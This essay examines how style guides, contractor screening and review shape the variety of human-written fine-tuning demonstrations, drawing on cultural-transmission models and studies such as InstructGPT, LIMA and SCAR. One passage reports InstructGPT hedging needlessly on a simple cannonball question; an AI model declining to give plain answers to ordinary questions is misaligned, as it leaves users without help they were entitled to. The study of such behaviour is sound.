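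More recent fieldwork has not filled the gap. Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026), in *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, followed children in two communities in southern Ethiopia for about 120 hours and recorded 341 instances of learning. Teaching was more common for opaque skills and knowledge, where a learner cannot see how an action leads to its goal. Norms and rituals, the usual subjects of concerted transmission, are often opaque. But the study's comparison of whom children learned from used only the vertical, horizontal and oblique categories, so it does not show how often several people pressed the same lesson on one child.

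In 1995 Guglielmino and colleagues compared 47 cultural traits across 277 African societies. *Diffusion and Inheritance of Language and Culture* explains that they tested whether societies with similar traits also had related languages, lived near each other or had similar environments. Related languages suggest inheritance from common ancestors, nearness suggests borrowing, and similar environments suggest adaptation. Only a few traits showed the tight geographic clustering expected if neighbours had copied each other. Guglielmino and colleagues thought families had most probably passed on the traits that stayed stable over time.

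The study adds evidence that differences between groups can last for many generations, as the theory of concerted transmission predicts. It can't show whether members of each group were alike, because its source, the *Ethnographic Atlas*, describes each society as a whole. A society where everyone follows a custom and one where a bare majority does could receive the same code. The study also compared environments using only six types of habitat, so adaptation may explain more of the pattern than it appeared to.

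A custom's stability over time does not show how it was transmitted, either. In *Semes and Genes in Africa*, which used the same atlas for 36 ethnic groups, Hewlett and colleagues name two mechanisms that could preserve customs when a people migrates: teaching by parents and the influence of whatever is common in the group. Both produce slow change, so a custom that has lasted for centuries could have been preserved by either one, or by elders who all insisted on it.

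## From the style guide to the writers

Companies that commission demonstrations put their demands in writing, which should make this stage of transmission much easier to study than an initiation, but most of the documents are private. Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 description of InstructGPT is still one of the fullest public accounts. Most of what we know about newer projects comes from contractors and from journalists who have seen leaked documents.

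### Recruitment and screening

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors from a larger pool of candidates with a four-part test. Candidates flagged passages that might upset people, and researchers compared the flags with their own. Candidates then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and researchers compared these rankings with their own too. They also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and researchers scored the answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average score of 6 for the written answers, but did not apply these cutoffs strictly.

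Candidates therefore did well largely by agreeing with the people who would later write their instructions. In the classroom example, this is like admitting only pupils whose letters already resemble the teacher's. Suppose such a test halves the variance of the pupils' old habits, from 9 to 4.5. If pupils give the teacher a weight of 0.8, the variance within the class after the lessons is 0.43 instead of 0.61. With a weight of 0.2, it is 3.13 instead of 6.01. Selection matters most for traits on which the guide has little influence, and its effect on those traits could easily be mistaken for an effect of the guide.

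OpenAI tested judgement about sensitive material, though, not prose style. The test would have made the writers' greetings or sentence lengths more alike only if these happened to correlate with the judgements it covered.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second, unscreened group through the same vendors. This group produced no training data. When ranking model answers, its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened contractors, so there is no sign here that screening made people's judgements more alike. These figures don't measure how similar the demonstrations were, because two people can agree on which answer is better and still write very different answers.

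The contractors had some things in common anyway. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree. But they came from many countries. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%.

Some later projects have looked for people who write for a living. *The write stuff* (The Guardian Weekly, 2024) is a freelance journalist's account of working alongside novelists, academics and other freelance journalists, mainly writing model answers to imaginary chatbot questions. The news-industry site Nieman Lab describes a recruiter who offered a recent journalism graduate a "writing expert" role although she had never done data work. Teachers and editors have already taught such writers to put the main point first and cut repetition. If their demonstrations show these habits, a style guide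 that recommends the same habits may have contributed little.

Other projects recruit people with varied knowledge. According to Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything from farming* (2026), OpenAI had contractors from various occupations develop tasks that reflected their real work. A farmer and a pilot will write about different things, but the same tone rules can apply to both.

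### What companies put in the guides

OpenAI's researchers wrote detailed instructions for each InstructGPT task, and contractors used them to write demonstrations and to choose between answers. OpenAI published the instructions for the final evaluations, in which the researchers asked contractors to favour clear language and answers to the question the user meant to ask. They counted rambling and repeating the question as faults. For borderline cases, they asked contractors to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

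The researchers amended the instructions when they found them confusing or inconsistent. They also deliberately changed the priorities between stages. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore prefer different answers at the two stages without changing their opinion.

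In one case, Ouyang and colleagues linked an instruction to the finished model's behavior. They had told contractors to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty), and InstructGPT later hedged even on simple questions. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that too many unpredictable factors were involved. They suspected that contractors had ranked hedged answers too highly and that the reward model had learned this preference. They did not test this explanation, which involves preference training rather than demonstrations.

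For a more recent project, OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation by Cox (2026) for the news site 404 Media. The contractors summarise what the user wanted, then rate and criticise several answers. One guide describes the ideal style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

Two other outlets retold the 404 Media investigation and added details. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that contractors score answers from one to seven, and that OpenAI wants fewer emojis, less flattery and less "AI-speak". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds patronising tones to the faults. ChatGPT is allowed to say it found some information, but not that it likes something "as a chef". Since these contractors rate answers and do not write them,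 the rules reach the model through preference training. The rules still give an idea of how a company specifies tone.

Most of these rules are prohibitions, which need not make writing more uniform. Suppose half of all answers open with the same stock phrase and ten other openings share the rest equally. The chance that two answers open alike (the collision probability) is 0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275, so there are effectively 1/0.275 ≈ 3.6 different openings. If a company bans the stock phrase and the answers that used it spread evenly over the other ten openings, the effective number rises to ten. If the company instead requires one particular opening, as the invented guide in the barking dog example did, the number falls to one. The theory predicts low variance for features where a guide singles out one way of writing, and a ban on clichés could increase variance.

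Some guides teach with contrasting examples. Futurism describes safety guidelines, uncovered by the magazine *Inc.*, in which the data-labelling company Surge AI paired similar requests on the same topic, one that a chatbot should refuse and one that it should answer. Surge told *Inc.* that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. Pairs like these can show writers fairly precisely where a boundary lies while leaving open how to phrase a refusal.

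### Questions and drafts

No guide covers everything, so writers ask questions. OpenAI's researchers answered them in a chat room that all InstructGPT contractors shared, so a reply to one contractor about an odd case could become a rule for all 40. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small partly to make this close communication possible. All 19 respondents to a second survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do.

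The demonstrations were mostly very short. For prompts that contractors had written, which made up about 89% of the training set, the median answer was 18 tokens, perhaps a dozen words. For prompts from OpenAI's customers, it was 39 tokens. A writer can hardly fit an expression of sympathy, a practical step and an offer of further help into a dozen words. The researchers also made several training items from some of the contractors' prompts by combining the same instruction with different sets of examples, so the 13,000 items contain fewer than 13,000 separate pieces of writing. InstructGPT is a good source on how a company manages writers, but a poor one on what happens when many people write long answers in a prescribed tone.

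The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025) describes a much larger operation from a writer's point of view. The author worked until September 2025 for a data company with tens of thousands of contractors. The author answered a recruitment message aimed at postgraduates, watched an onboarding video, read long documents on how to rate accuracy, instruction following, writing style and safety, and took an online assessment. On the first project, writers had to find a public-domain image, think up a prompt that required reasoning about it, and write the ideal answer. They had up to three hours for a conversation of several turns.

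About 30 writers worked under a team leader, who explained the instructions on regular calls. She was often as uninformed as they were, because each level of the hierarchy knew only what the level above had passed on. The company changed the instructions constantly and without warning. It dismissed the team leader after two months and moved the author from project to project.

In an organisation like this, a writer may learn directly from the team leader instead of the guide. If two leaders understand a rule differently, their teams will write differently even if every writer follows instructions. Changing the guide has a similar effect on the dataset. If a company changes the recommended length from 6 sentences to 10 halfway through a project, it adds as much variance as the two disagreeing teachers did in the classroom example, even though all its writers follow the same rule at any one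 time.

### Review and rejection

At the company The Spinoff described, reviewers checked every task before it went to the client. The company tracked each writer's review scores and speed, and threatened to remove people from projects if either fell too low.

Review can make a dataset more uniform in two ways. Writers may learn from the scores and change how they write, which is transmission. Reviewers may also reject unusual answers, which is selection and works even if no writer learns anything. If the lengths of drafts follow a bell curve and reviewers reject every draft more than two standard deviations from the average, they lose less than 5% of the drafts, but the variance in length among the rest is 23% lower. If they reject every draft more than one standard deviation away, they lose 32% of the drafts and the variance is 71% lower.

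Real reviewers don't reject answers merely for being far from average. They should reject an inaccurate answer of ordinary length, and may accept an accurate but unusual one. But the calculation shows that if reviewers dislike unusual answers, rejecting even a small share of drafts can matter, because extreme answers contribute a lot to the variance. Sending a draft back for rewriting would have a similar effect on the dataset without losing the item.

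*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes review that seems to be nearly pure selection. On OpenAI projects, some of them with more than ten thousand contractors, reviewers look for colleagues who secretly use AI. Signs include repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. Reviewers are told to judge the overall pattern and not to tell contractors what aroused suspicion, because that would make AI use easier to hide. A contractor who loses the job this way has had little chance to learn what the reviewers wanted.

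Secret AI use also makes it harder to tell why writers' answers resemble each other. One contractor told Cox that, in a group of thousands, tons of people had been caught doing it. Writers who paste in text from the same chatbot share a second source besides the guide. Their answers would be similar, and someone who looked only at the finished dataset could easily attribute the similarity to the company's instructions.

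### How well the transmission models fit

The guide and its authors fit the role of the single teacher well. A shared chat room strengthens the resemblance because it extends the teaching to cases the guide leaves out. Ouyang and colleagues say this teaching is why the model reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'.

Screening and review look more like concerted transmission. How much reviewers resemble a council of agreeing elders depends on how consistently they judge. The best available figure is again the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors. If two people's opinions about which of two answers is better follow bell curves with a correlation of r, they will choose the same answer with probability

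1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0 they agree half the time, as they would by chance. Agreement of 72.6% corresponds to r ≈ 0.65. The conversion is rough because it ignores ties, which OpenAI allowed. It also overstates the effect of the shared instructions, because people who had never seen them would presumably also prefer a correct answer to a false one.

In the earlier village example, a correlation of 0.65 did not make the elders interchangeable. If reviewers are no more consistent than this, a writer's scores will depend noticeably on who reviews the work. Reviewers with a precise rubric may be more consistent, but if they agree almost perfectly, they are in effect a single teacher, and the concerted transmission model no longer gives a reason to expect slow change.

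The evidence on the pace of change favours the one-to-many model. OpenAI revised its instructions during the InstructGPT project, The Spinoff's author complained of constant changes, and a Project Lily reviewer made the same complaint, adding that the guidelines often contradicted themselves. But this evidence only covers how fast the instructions change. To find out whether the writers' work changes as fast, someone would have to compare demonstrations from before and after a revision.

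Writers also learn from each other, which neither model includes. The Spinoff's author and colleagues had private chats, and contractors on the OpenAI projects post suspicious examples in a shared channel and ask whether they are AI-generated. This horizontal transmission could spread one reading of the rules through a whole project, or let several local readings develop side by side.

Another difference is that the writers are paid. An initiation is supposed to change a novice's convictions, whereas a contractor only has to submit acceptable text. A writer who privately finds the prescribed sympathy false can still produce it 300 times and never use it in a letter to a friend. This hardly matters for the dataset, since the model trains only on the text, but it matters more for how long the habit lasts. Writers who merely comply will probably drop a rule as soon as the company does, while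 novices who have adopted a norm may keep it for life and pass it on.

Compliance can also fail without anyone noticing. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about sometimes choosing the worst answers deliberately, or choosing at random. The contractor was rating answers, not writing them, and bad ratings are probably harder to spot than bad prose. But the threat of removal controls only what reviewers can detect. An elder who has known a child for years can judge whether the child has learned a lesson better than a reviewer can from one anonymous draft.

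### Instruction bias

None of these accounts measures how much instructions change what people write. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) measured this for a related kind of work in *Don't Blame the Annotator*. They studied 14 benchmarks, which are sets of questions for testing language models. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, had written the questions from instructions that typically consisted of a short task description and a handful of examples.

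Parmar and colleagues read the examples for each benchmark and looked for recurring patterns of at least two words. They merged patterns that were nearly the same and called the most frequent one the dominant pattern. In MC-TACO, a benchmark on the understanding of time, the instructions for questions about the duration of events contained three examples, all beginning with "how long did". They therefore searched for "how long" followed by an auxiliary verb, such as "did" or "was", and counted by computer how often crowdworkers had used this pattern.

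On average, 72.7% of the instruction examples for a task shared the dominant pattern, and so did 60.5% of the questions crowdworkers wrote. Parmar and colleagues call this instruction bias. The table shows the five benchmarks in which the pattern was more common in the data than in the instructions, followed by three in which it was less common.

| Benchmark | Dominant pattern | Instruction examples | Training questions | Test questions |
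|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARIQ | "Are you", "Would you", "Do you" | 72.2% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| DuoRC | "What", "Who", "How" or "How old" plus auxiliary verb | 70.0% | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| MultiRC | "What" plus auxiliary verb | 14.3% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| Quoref | "What is the name" and variants | 36.4% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| ROPES | "Which" plus auxiliary verb | 42.9% | 74.1% | 20.7% |
| PIQA | "How do", "How can" | 66.7% | 43.7% | 42.9% |
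| HotpotQA | "Which" or "What" plus auxiliary verb, sometimes after "In", "Of" or "From" | 87.5% | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| CosmosQA | "What" plus auxiliary verb | 87.5% | 45.1% | 38.4% |

MC-TACO raises the averages because Parmar and colleagues count its five question types separately. Each type has its own instructions and only two or three examples, all of which follow the pattern. If we count MC-TACO once, the average share falls from 72.7% to about 65% for instruction examples and from 62% to about 56% for test questions, but the patterns are still very common.

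Conformist bias would produce increases like the one in Quoref, where writers used the most common pattern more often than it appeared in the examples. But the pattern became less common in the other nine benchmarks, and in ROPES it became more common only in the training questions. Parmar and colleagues observe that the five benchmarks with an increase had a relatively large number of examples, so providing more examples does not necessarily help. These five may also have seen increases because their patterns started lower, at 47% of the examples on average compared with 75% in the other nine, and so had more room to rise.

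A simpler explanation for the high shares is that "What is" is an ordinary way to begin a question, and crowdworkers might have used it just as often without any examples. Parmar and colleagues reply that benchmarks with similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. They also tested this by asking ten graduate students in language processing to write five questions for each of two tasks, with or without examples in the instructions.

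| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO: share of questions with "how long" | 38% | 68% |
| MC-TACO: number of different patterns | 10 | 4 |
| Quoref: share of questions with "What is the name" | 8% | 32% |
| Quoref: number of different patterns | 9 | 5 |

The experiment is small, but it makes the comparison that the style-guide hypothesis needs, between similar people doing the same task with and without the examples. The effects are large. With the examples, the chance that two randomly chosen MC-TACO questions both contain "how long" rises from about 14% to 46%. For "What is the name" in Quoref, it rises from less than 1% to about 10%.

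If we treat the examples as the teacher, we can roughly estimate how much weight the students gave them. Every MC-TACO example contained "how long", and the students moved from 38% to 68%, about half the way to 100%. In Quoref, 36.4% of the examples contained the dominant pattern, and the students moved from 8% to 32%, about 85% of the way to 36.4%.

The crowdworkers who wrote the real Quoref questions used the phrase more often than the examples did, in between 57% and 60% of questions. The classroom formula averages a writer's old habit with the lesson, so it can't explain a rate above that of the examples unless the crowdworkers already favored the phrase much more than the students did. Perhaps people who are paid to write many questions settle on wording that is quick to produce and that they know is acceptable. Writers who work against a clock, like The Spinoff's author, have a similar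 incentive.

Parmar and colleagues also checked whether models pick up the patterns. They trained models only on questions that contained the dominant pattern and then tested them on questions with and without it. The smaller models scored 24.5% lower on questions without the pattern, and the larger ones 8.3% lower. After training on all the questions, the gaps shrank to 7.1% and 2.6%. These scores measure how well a model answers, not how varied its answers are, but they show that a pattern in a few instruction examples can be passed on by hundreds of writers and affect a model trained on their work.

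It is uncertain how much of this carries over to assistants, because these crowdworkers wrote test questions, while a demonstration writer answers a prompt that someone else often wrote. A ten-word question has few parts that can vary, and its opening largely determines its form. An answer of several paragraphs has more parts for a writer to copy, such as the greeting, the use of lists and the closing offer, but its content also has to follow the prompt. Parmar and colleagues expect the true bias to be larger than their figures, partly because they counted only short word patterns.

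The study is most relevant to the worked examples in a style guide. The tasks allowed far more kinds of question than the dominant patterns cover. Quoref, for instance, was meant to test whether a model can work out which person or thing a passage refers to, and many questions can test this without asking for a name. Writers seem to have treated incidental features of the examples as part of the instructions. So if a company's writers all study the same few examples, their answers could share structure and even content, though the guide has only modest rules about tone.

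Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each writer a different random sample. In the classroom model, this is like replacing one teacher with many. A company could run a good experiment on assistants by keeping the rules the same, giving half its writers a fixed set of examples and the other half changing ones, and comparing how much the answers vary within each half.

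## How much the writers' demonstrations still differ

If a style guide works like a single teacher, the demonstrations should be alike. To check this, we need to separate two kinds of difference, because writers can differ from each other and one writer's answers can also differ among themselves. If every writer contributes equally,

variance of the dataset = variance between writers' averages + average variance within one writer's work

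Suppose the trait is the number of sentences in an answer. The writers' averages have a variance of 4 and each writer's own answers have a variance of 9, so the variance of the dataset is 13. Say 6 of the 9 comes from differences between prompts, since naming a capital city takes one sentence and planning a holiday may take twenty, and the other 3 is variation in a writer's answers that the prompts don't explain. The table shows what happens if a guide gives every writer the same average length and changes nothing else.

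| Source of variance | Without a guide | With the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 6 | 6 |
| Differences between writers | 4 | 0 |
| Remaining variation | 3 | 3 |
| Whole dataset | 13 | 9 |
| Answers by different writers to one prompt | 7 | 3 |

The guide lowers the variance of the whole dataset by 31% and the variance among answers to a single prompt by 57%. The second figure matters more for mode collapse but is harder to obtain, because several people must answer each prompt. Even the first split requires a record of who wrote what. Standard fine-tuning ignores that record, as *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) points out for labelled data.

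### Traits that a guide names

Since pupils can copy only what a teacher shows, a guide should shrink differences mainly in the traits it names.

*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually clear examples of these traits. It summarises the guidelines for more than 50 people who wrote demonstrations for a family of Polish language models. Answers had to be in correct, formal Polish unless the task called for something else. Separate rules covered headings, bold text, emoticons, tables and list punctuation. Writers had to hedge when discussing ethical dilemmas, for example by writing that most societies do not accept something rather than that it is forbidden.

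The guide also covered opinions. When asked whether coffee is better than tea, the model was supposed to reply that it depends on individual preferences. So writers don't always have more freedom over opinions than over tone, and a company that wants neutral answers can remove a whole range of views from its demonstrations with one rule.

Ideas and examples are harder to prescribe. Two writers who follow all these rules while explaining inflation will both use a formal tone and the same formatting, but one may write about the price of bread and the other about a savings account. The Polish guide even required variety in places, as writers had to rephrase successive questions on the same topic and use both masculine and feminine forms in prompts.

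These writers were under strong pressure to conform. New ones trained for four weeks, everyone attended weekly meetings, and an experienced colleague reviewed all the work. But Pęzik and colleagues did not calculate agreement between the writers, because they considered the usual scores unsuitable for tasks such as writing e-mails. They also note that people who write demonstrations now have to learn the style of chatbot answers, which has become a recognisable variety of language. Writers on separate projects could therefore converge on that style even if their guides had nothing in common.

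### Variation among Meta's writers

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta made one of the few direct remarks by a developer on how much demonstrations vary, in *LLAMA 2*. They collected 27,540 demonstrations through outside vendors and wrote that even with proficient annotators, "each individual writes with significant variation". They added that a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations learns this diversity, including the poorly executed answers at the tail end.

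Taken literally, the remark describes variation within each person's work, but it could also mean that individuals differ from each other. Touvron and colleagues gave no figure for either. They were explaining that they had come to favour preference training because people are arguably more consistent when comparing two answers than when writing one. Much of the variation they had in mind was therefore in quality, which can vary even when all the answers have the same structure.

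Still, the remark counts against strong uniformity, because considerable variation apparently remained after a demanding selection of writers and a review of their work. One test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In others, candidates had to agree with Meta's judgements on at least 80% of the questions about sensitive topics and the ranking of answers, and on more than 26 of 31 questions about quality. Finally, they answered at least six prompts, and Meta's researchers assessed each answer. Once the writers were selected, reviewers approved, rejected or edited each demonstration, and their edits could change its structure and style.

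The instructions Meta published are mostly about quality, though. Writers were to give informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless answers and to avoid certain kinds of content. If Meta had no detailed rules on tone or layout, Llama 2 shows how much variety remains under a loose guide, but is weak evidence of how much would remain under a strict one.

Touvron and colleagues also found that demonstrations from different vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. One-to-many transmission would make the vendors' demonstrations differ if each vendor trained its own writers. But the researchers compared the resulting models, not the demonstrations, and one vendor's writers may simply have made more mistakes.

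### Recognising the writer

If writers were interchangeable, nobody could tell from a text which of them wrote it. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this on three benchmarks for which crowdworkers wrote questions or sentences. They trained a language model, BERT, to recognize texts by each benchmark's five most productive writers and scored it by F1, which combines the share of a writer's texts the model found with how often its attributions to that writer were right. A perfect score is 1.

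For CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the scores for the five writers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. For OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the score was 0.8 for the most productive writer, who had written 24% of the questions. Recognition was much worse for MNLI, where all the scores were below 0.5. For that dataset, 380 people had written more than 400,000 sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither.

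These habits also affected how well models answered the questions. When Geva and colleagues held back all the questions by five less productive OpenBookQA writers, a model trained on the rest scored between 12 and 23 percentage points lower on them than on a random sample of the same size. They repeated this with five different groups of writers, and accuracy fell every time. To check whether some writers had just set harder questions, the researchers moved a small part of a productive writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on both question-answering benchmarks, which difficulty alone would not explain. On MNLI the change was marginal.

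A more recent study by Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looks at longer pieces of reasoning. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each decision in their own words. One wrote the longest explanations on average, and another most often used the first person and words such as "might" and "could".

From a single explanation, these and similar surface features identified the writer 50% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. An embedding of the sentences, decision and explanation did so only 42% of the time, because it mostly reflected what the sentences were about. When Chen and colleagues removed the part of each response's embedding that pointed in the same direction as the embedding of the two sentences, accuracy rose to about 57% for one explanation and 96% for the average of 50 by the same person. Some of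 this accuracy may come from the decisions included in the embedding, since the four people favoured different ones.

However, writers can be recognisable even when little of the variance lies between them. Suppose two writers' sentence lengths each follow a bell curve, and their averages are half a standard deviation apart. The difference between the writers accounts for only 6% of the total variance, and the best possible guess from one sentence is right about 60% of the time. With 50 sentences, the guess is right 96% of the time, although the writers differ no more than before. Fifty independent traits in one text, each differing by the same amount, would have the same effect. A style guide could therefore remove most of the variance between writers and still leave them easy to recognise.

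The strongest current models can even identify a text's author without a list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, one at a time. It named the right reviewer for 55% of them, although neither the reviews nor their authorship had been public. Reviewers all do the same job for the same readers, so this is good evidence that writers keep individual traits even within a shared genre.

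A reviewer's opinions and favourite references may identify them as much as their style does. Desai and colleagues found that having an AI rewrite a text only partly protected its author's anonymity, which suggests that some of the clues were not in the wording. If so, tone rules would leave those clues largely intact. Most demonstration writers would probably remain anonymous anyway, because identifying them depends on how much of their writing a model has seen before. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified none of the people who wrote 91 stories, all of them unknown to it, but unknown writers can still differ from one another as much as known ones.

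### Human answers compared with a model's

Recognition studies show that differences exist but not how large they are. The most useful measurements involve LIMA, a dataset of only 1,000 prompts and answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), researchers at Meta and several universities, used it to train a model. They suspected that a base model already has nearly all the knowledge it needs and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering, so they designed the dataset to have varied prompts and answers in a consistent style.

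The researchers wrote 200 of LIMA's 1,000 answers themselves and tried to keep a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. On Stack Exchange they discarded answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. LIMA is an imperfect sample of style-guided writing because only a fifth of its answers came from people trying to follow its style. Most of the rest became more consistent through selection.

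Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, compared three sets of answers to 407 LIMA prompts. Humans wrote the first set, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reworded those answers for the second while keeping their meaning, and GPT-3.5 wrote the third from scratch. The table gives the standard deviation of seven measures within each set.

| Measure | Human | Reworded by GPT-3.5 | Written by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
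| Word variety | 20.49 | 18.43 | 16.06 |
| Word variety, less sensitive to length | 4.38 | 6.04 | 5.31 |
| Average sentence length | 49.18 | 21.36 | 17.04 |
| Punctuation | 63.70 | 10.73 | 9.33 |
| Readability | 27.98 | 19.25 | 21.00 |
| Layout features such as headings and lists | 1.37 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 1.53 | 1.52 | 0.64 |

Word variety here is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Li and colleagues applied it to function words such as "the" and "and". The phrase "the dog and the cat and the bird" contains five function words but only two different ones, so its ratio is 40%. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, here an answer given its prompt. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice between four equally likely ones. A wide spread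 in perplexity means that some answers were much harder to predict than others.

Human answers varied more than GPT-3.5's answers on six of the seven measures. The exception was the more reliable of the two measures of word variety, which is less sensitive to length. On that measure, the human answers varied least. The other measure, the type-token ratio, falls as a text gets longer and repeats its function words. LIMA's answers range from an average of 92 tokens for the language tasks to 1,811 for wikiHow, so part of their spread of 20.49 on this ratio is probably due to length. For a separate set of 944 programming questions from Stack Exchange, people's answers varied more on both measures of word variety.

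GPT-3.5's answers were more predictable than the human answers, with an average perplexity of 2.51 compared with 4.42, and a lower average leaves less room for spread. Relative to the average, the spread in perplexity falls from 35% for the human answers to 25% for GPT-3.5's, a smaller drop than in the raw figures.

The reworded answers resemble what a perfectly enforced guide to form would produce, because one model rewrote all the sentences but kept each writer's ideas. The spread of sentence length, punctuation and layout fell by more than half, while the spread of perplexity hardly changed. However, Li and colleagues had chosen the 407 prompts partly by discarding cases where rewording changed the perplexity a lot. On all 1,000 LIMA prompts, rewording reduced the spread of perplexity by 27%, and answering from scratch, where one model also chose the content, reduced it by 55%.

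The comparison has two other limitations. First, it involves many people but only one model, and a single person who answered all 407 prompts would probably also be more consistent than a crowd. Second, it measures spread across different prompts, with one answer of each kind per prompt. In the sentence-count example, this spread is the variance of the whole dataset, most of which can come from differences between prompts and within each writer's work. The figures therefore support the claim that human demonstrations vary more than a model's, but they don't measure how much several writers' answers to the same prompt would vary.

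### Why developers want consistent answers

Developers have a practical reason to reduce this variety. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each set of answers to the 407 prompts. Another model then compared each fine-tuned model's output with GPT-4's. The win rate is the share of comparisons the fine-tuned model won, corrected for the judging model's bias toward longer answers. GPT-4 also rated the quality of 100 sampled training answers from each set.

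| Training answers | Helpfulness | Correctness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.86 | 4.14 | 1.93% |
| Reworded by GPT-3.5 | 3.79 | 4.00 | 3.64% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 3.91 | 4.16 | 5.67% |

All three win rates are low because a small model with little training was compared with a much stronger one. But the rate nearly tripled from the first row to the last at similar quality. Rewording alone almost doubled it, though the reworded answers scored slightly lower for quality.

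Consistency did not make up for low quality in the programming experiment. Answers by a weaker model, Llama 2 13B, were far more consistent in word variety than human ones but scored about 1.8 for quality, compared with 3.5 for the human answers. A model trained on Llama's answers solved 26.4% of test problems at the first attempt and 40.0% within ten attempts, while one trained on the human answers solved 26.6% and 41.6%. Training on GPT-3.5's answers, which were close to the human ones in quality, raised these figures to 31.0% and 47.1%.

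Li and colleagues conclude that more consistent answers of similar quality lead to better models. But their experiment does not isolate consistency, because the model-written answers were also more predictable, which may make them easier to learn from. Another problem is that the judge was a chatbot, which may favour text that resembles its own. The programming results avoid this problem, since tests determine whether a program works.

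In a further experiment, Li and colleagues selected examples instead of rewriting them. They trained a ranking model to score GPT-3.5's own answers above its reworded ones, and the reworded ones above human answers, provided that the quality was high enough. They then applied it to a mixed collection of 320,000 examples. A model trained on the 5,000 top-ranked examples had a win rate of 5.64%, compared with 3.86% for a model trained on the whole collection. The ranking favors resemblance to a chatbot as well as consistency, so the benefit could come from either.

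Zhou and colleagues report similar but less detailed evidence. In preliminary experiments, their consistent format generally improved performance. In a later experiment, a model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed their filters scored about half a point higher on a six-point helpfulness scale than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. The filters covered both quality and style, so the gain may owe little to style. Zhou and colleagues also found that varied prompts helped. A developer who follows their advice will look for varied questions answered in a consistent style, and may filter the demonstrations again after the writers and reviewers have finished. The final dataset can then be more uniform than the demonstrations the writers produced using the guide.

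### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures the effect of a guide on answers to ordinary user requests. Measuring it would require the same writers to answer the same prompts with and without a guide. Parmar and colleagues' experiment with ten graduate students comes closest, but it concerned short test questions.

A company could run the full version cheaply. Since writers cannot forget a guide once they have read it, all would first answer a set of prompts without it. Half would then receive the guide, and everyone would answer the same prompts again some weeks later. The half without the guide would show how much answers change through practice alone. If several writers answered each prompt and the company recorded who wrote what, researchers could calculate the variance between writers and within each writer's work, separately for traits the guide names and traits it leaves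 open. If the theory is right, the guided writers' averages should move closer together in the named traits and stay about as far apart in the others.

For fiction, some of the writing needed to compare work done with and without a style guide already exists. *Mind the Gap* (2025) assembled 2,650 human stories, 50 for each of 53 prompts, from a site where people post premises for stories they would like to read. A company could give 50 contractors the same premises and a style guide. But people who write stories online for pleasure may differ from contractors in many ways unrelated to the guide, so the contractors would also have to write some stories without it.

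## What supervised fine-tuning does with text from many writers

In the hunters' camp described earlier, six adults each gave away 4 portions of meat and four gave away 9, and a newcomer could average these amounts or copy the majority. A language model trained on a long record of such meals would ideally copy the proportions, answering "4" about 60% of the time and "9" about 40%.

This is because SFT minimises cross-entropy. The loss for each token in a demonstration is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is small when q is high and very large when q is close to zero. The table shows the average loss over the camp's record, using natural logarithms.

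| Probability the model gives to "4" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.754 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 0.8 | 0.778 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6. A model that nearly always answered "4" would match more of the records, but its loss on the 40% with "9" would be very large.

### A mixture of writers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give the general rule. If k people answer prompts equally often, the model with the lowest cross-entropy is

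f(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

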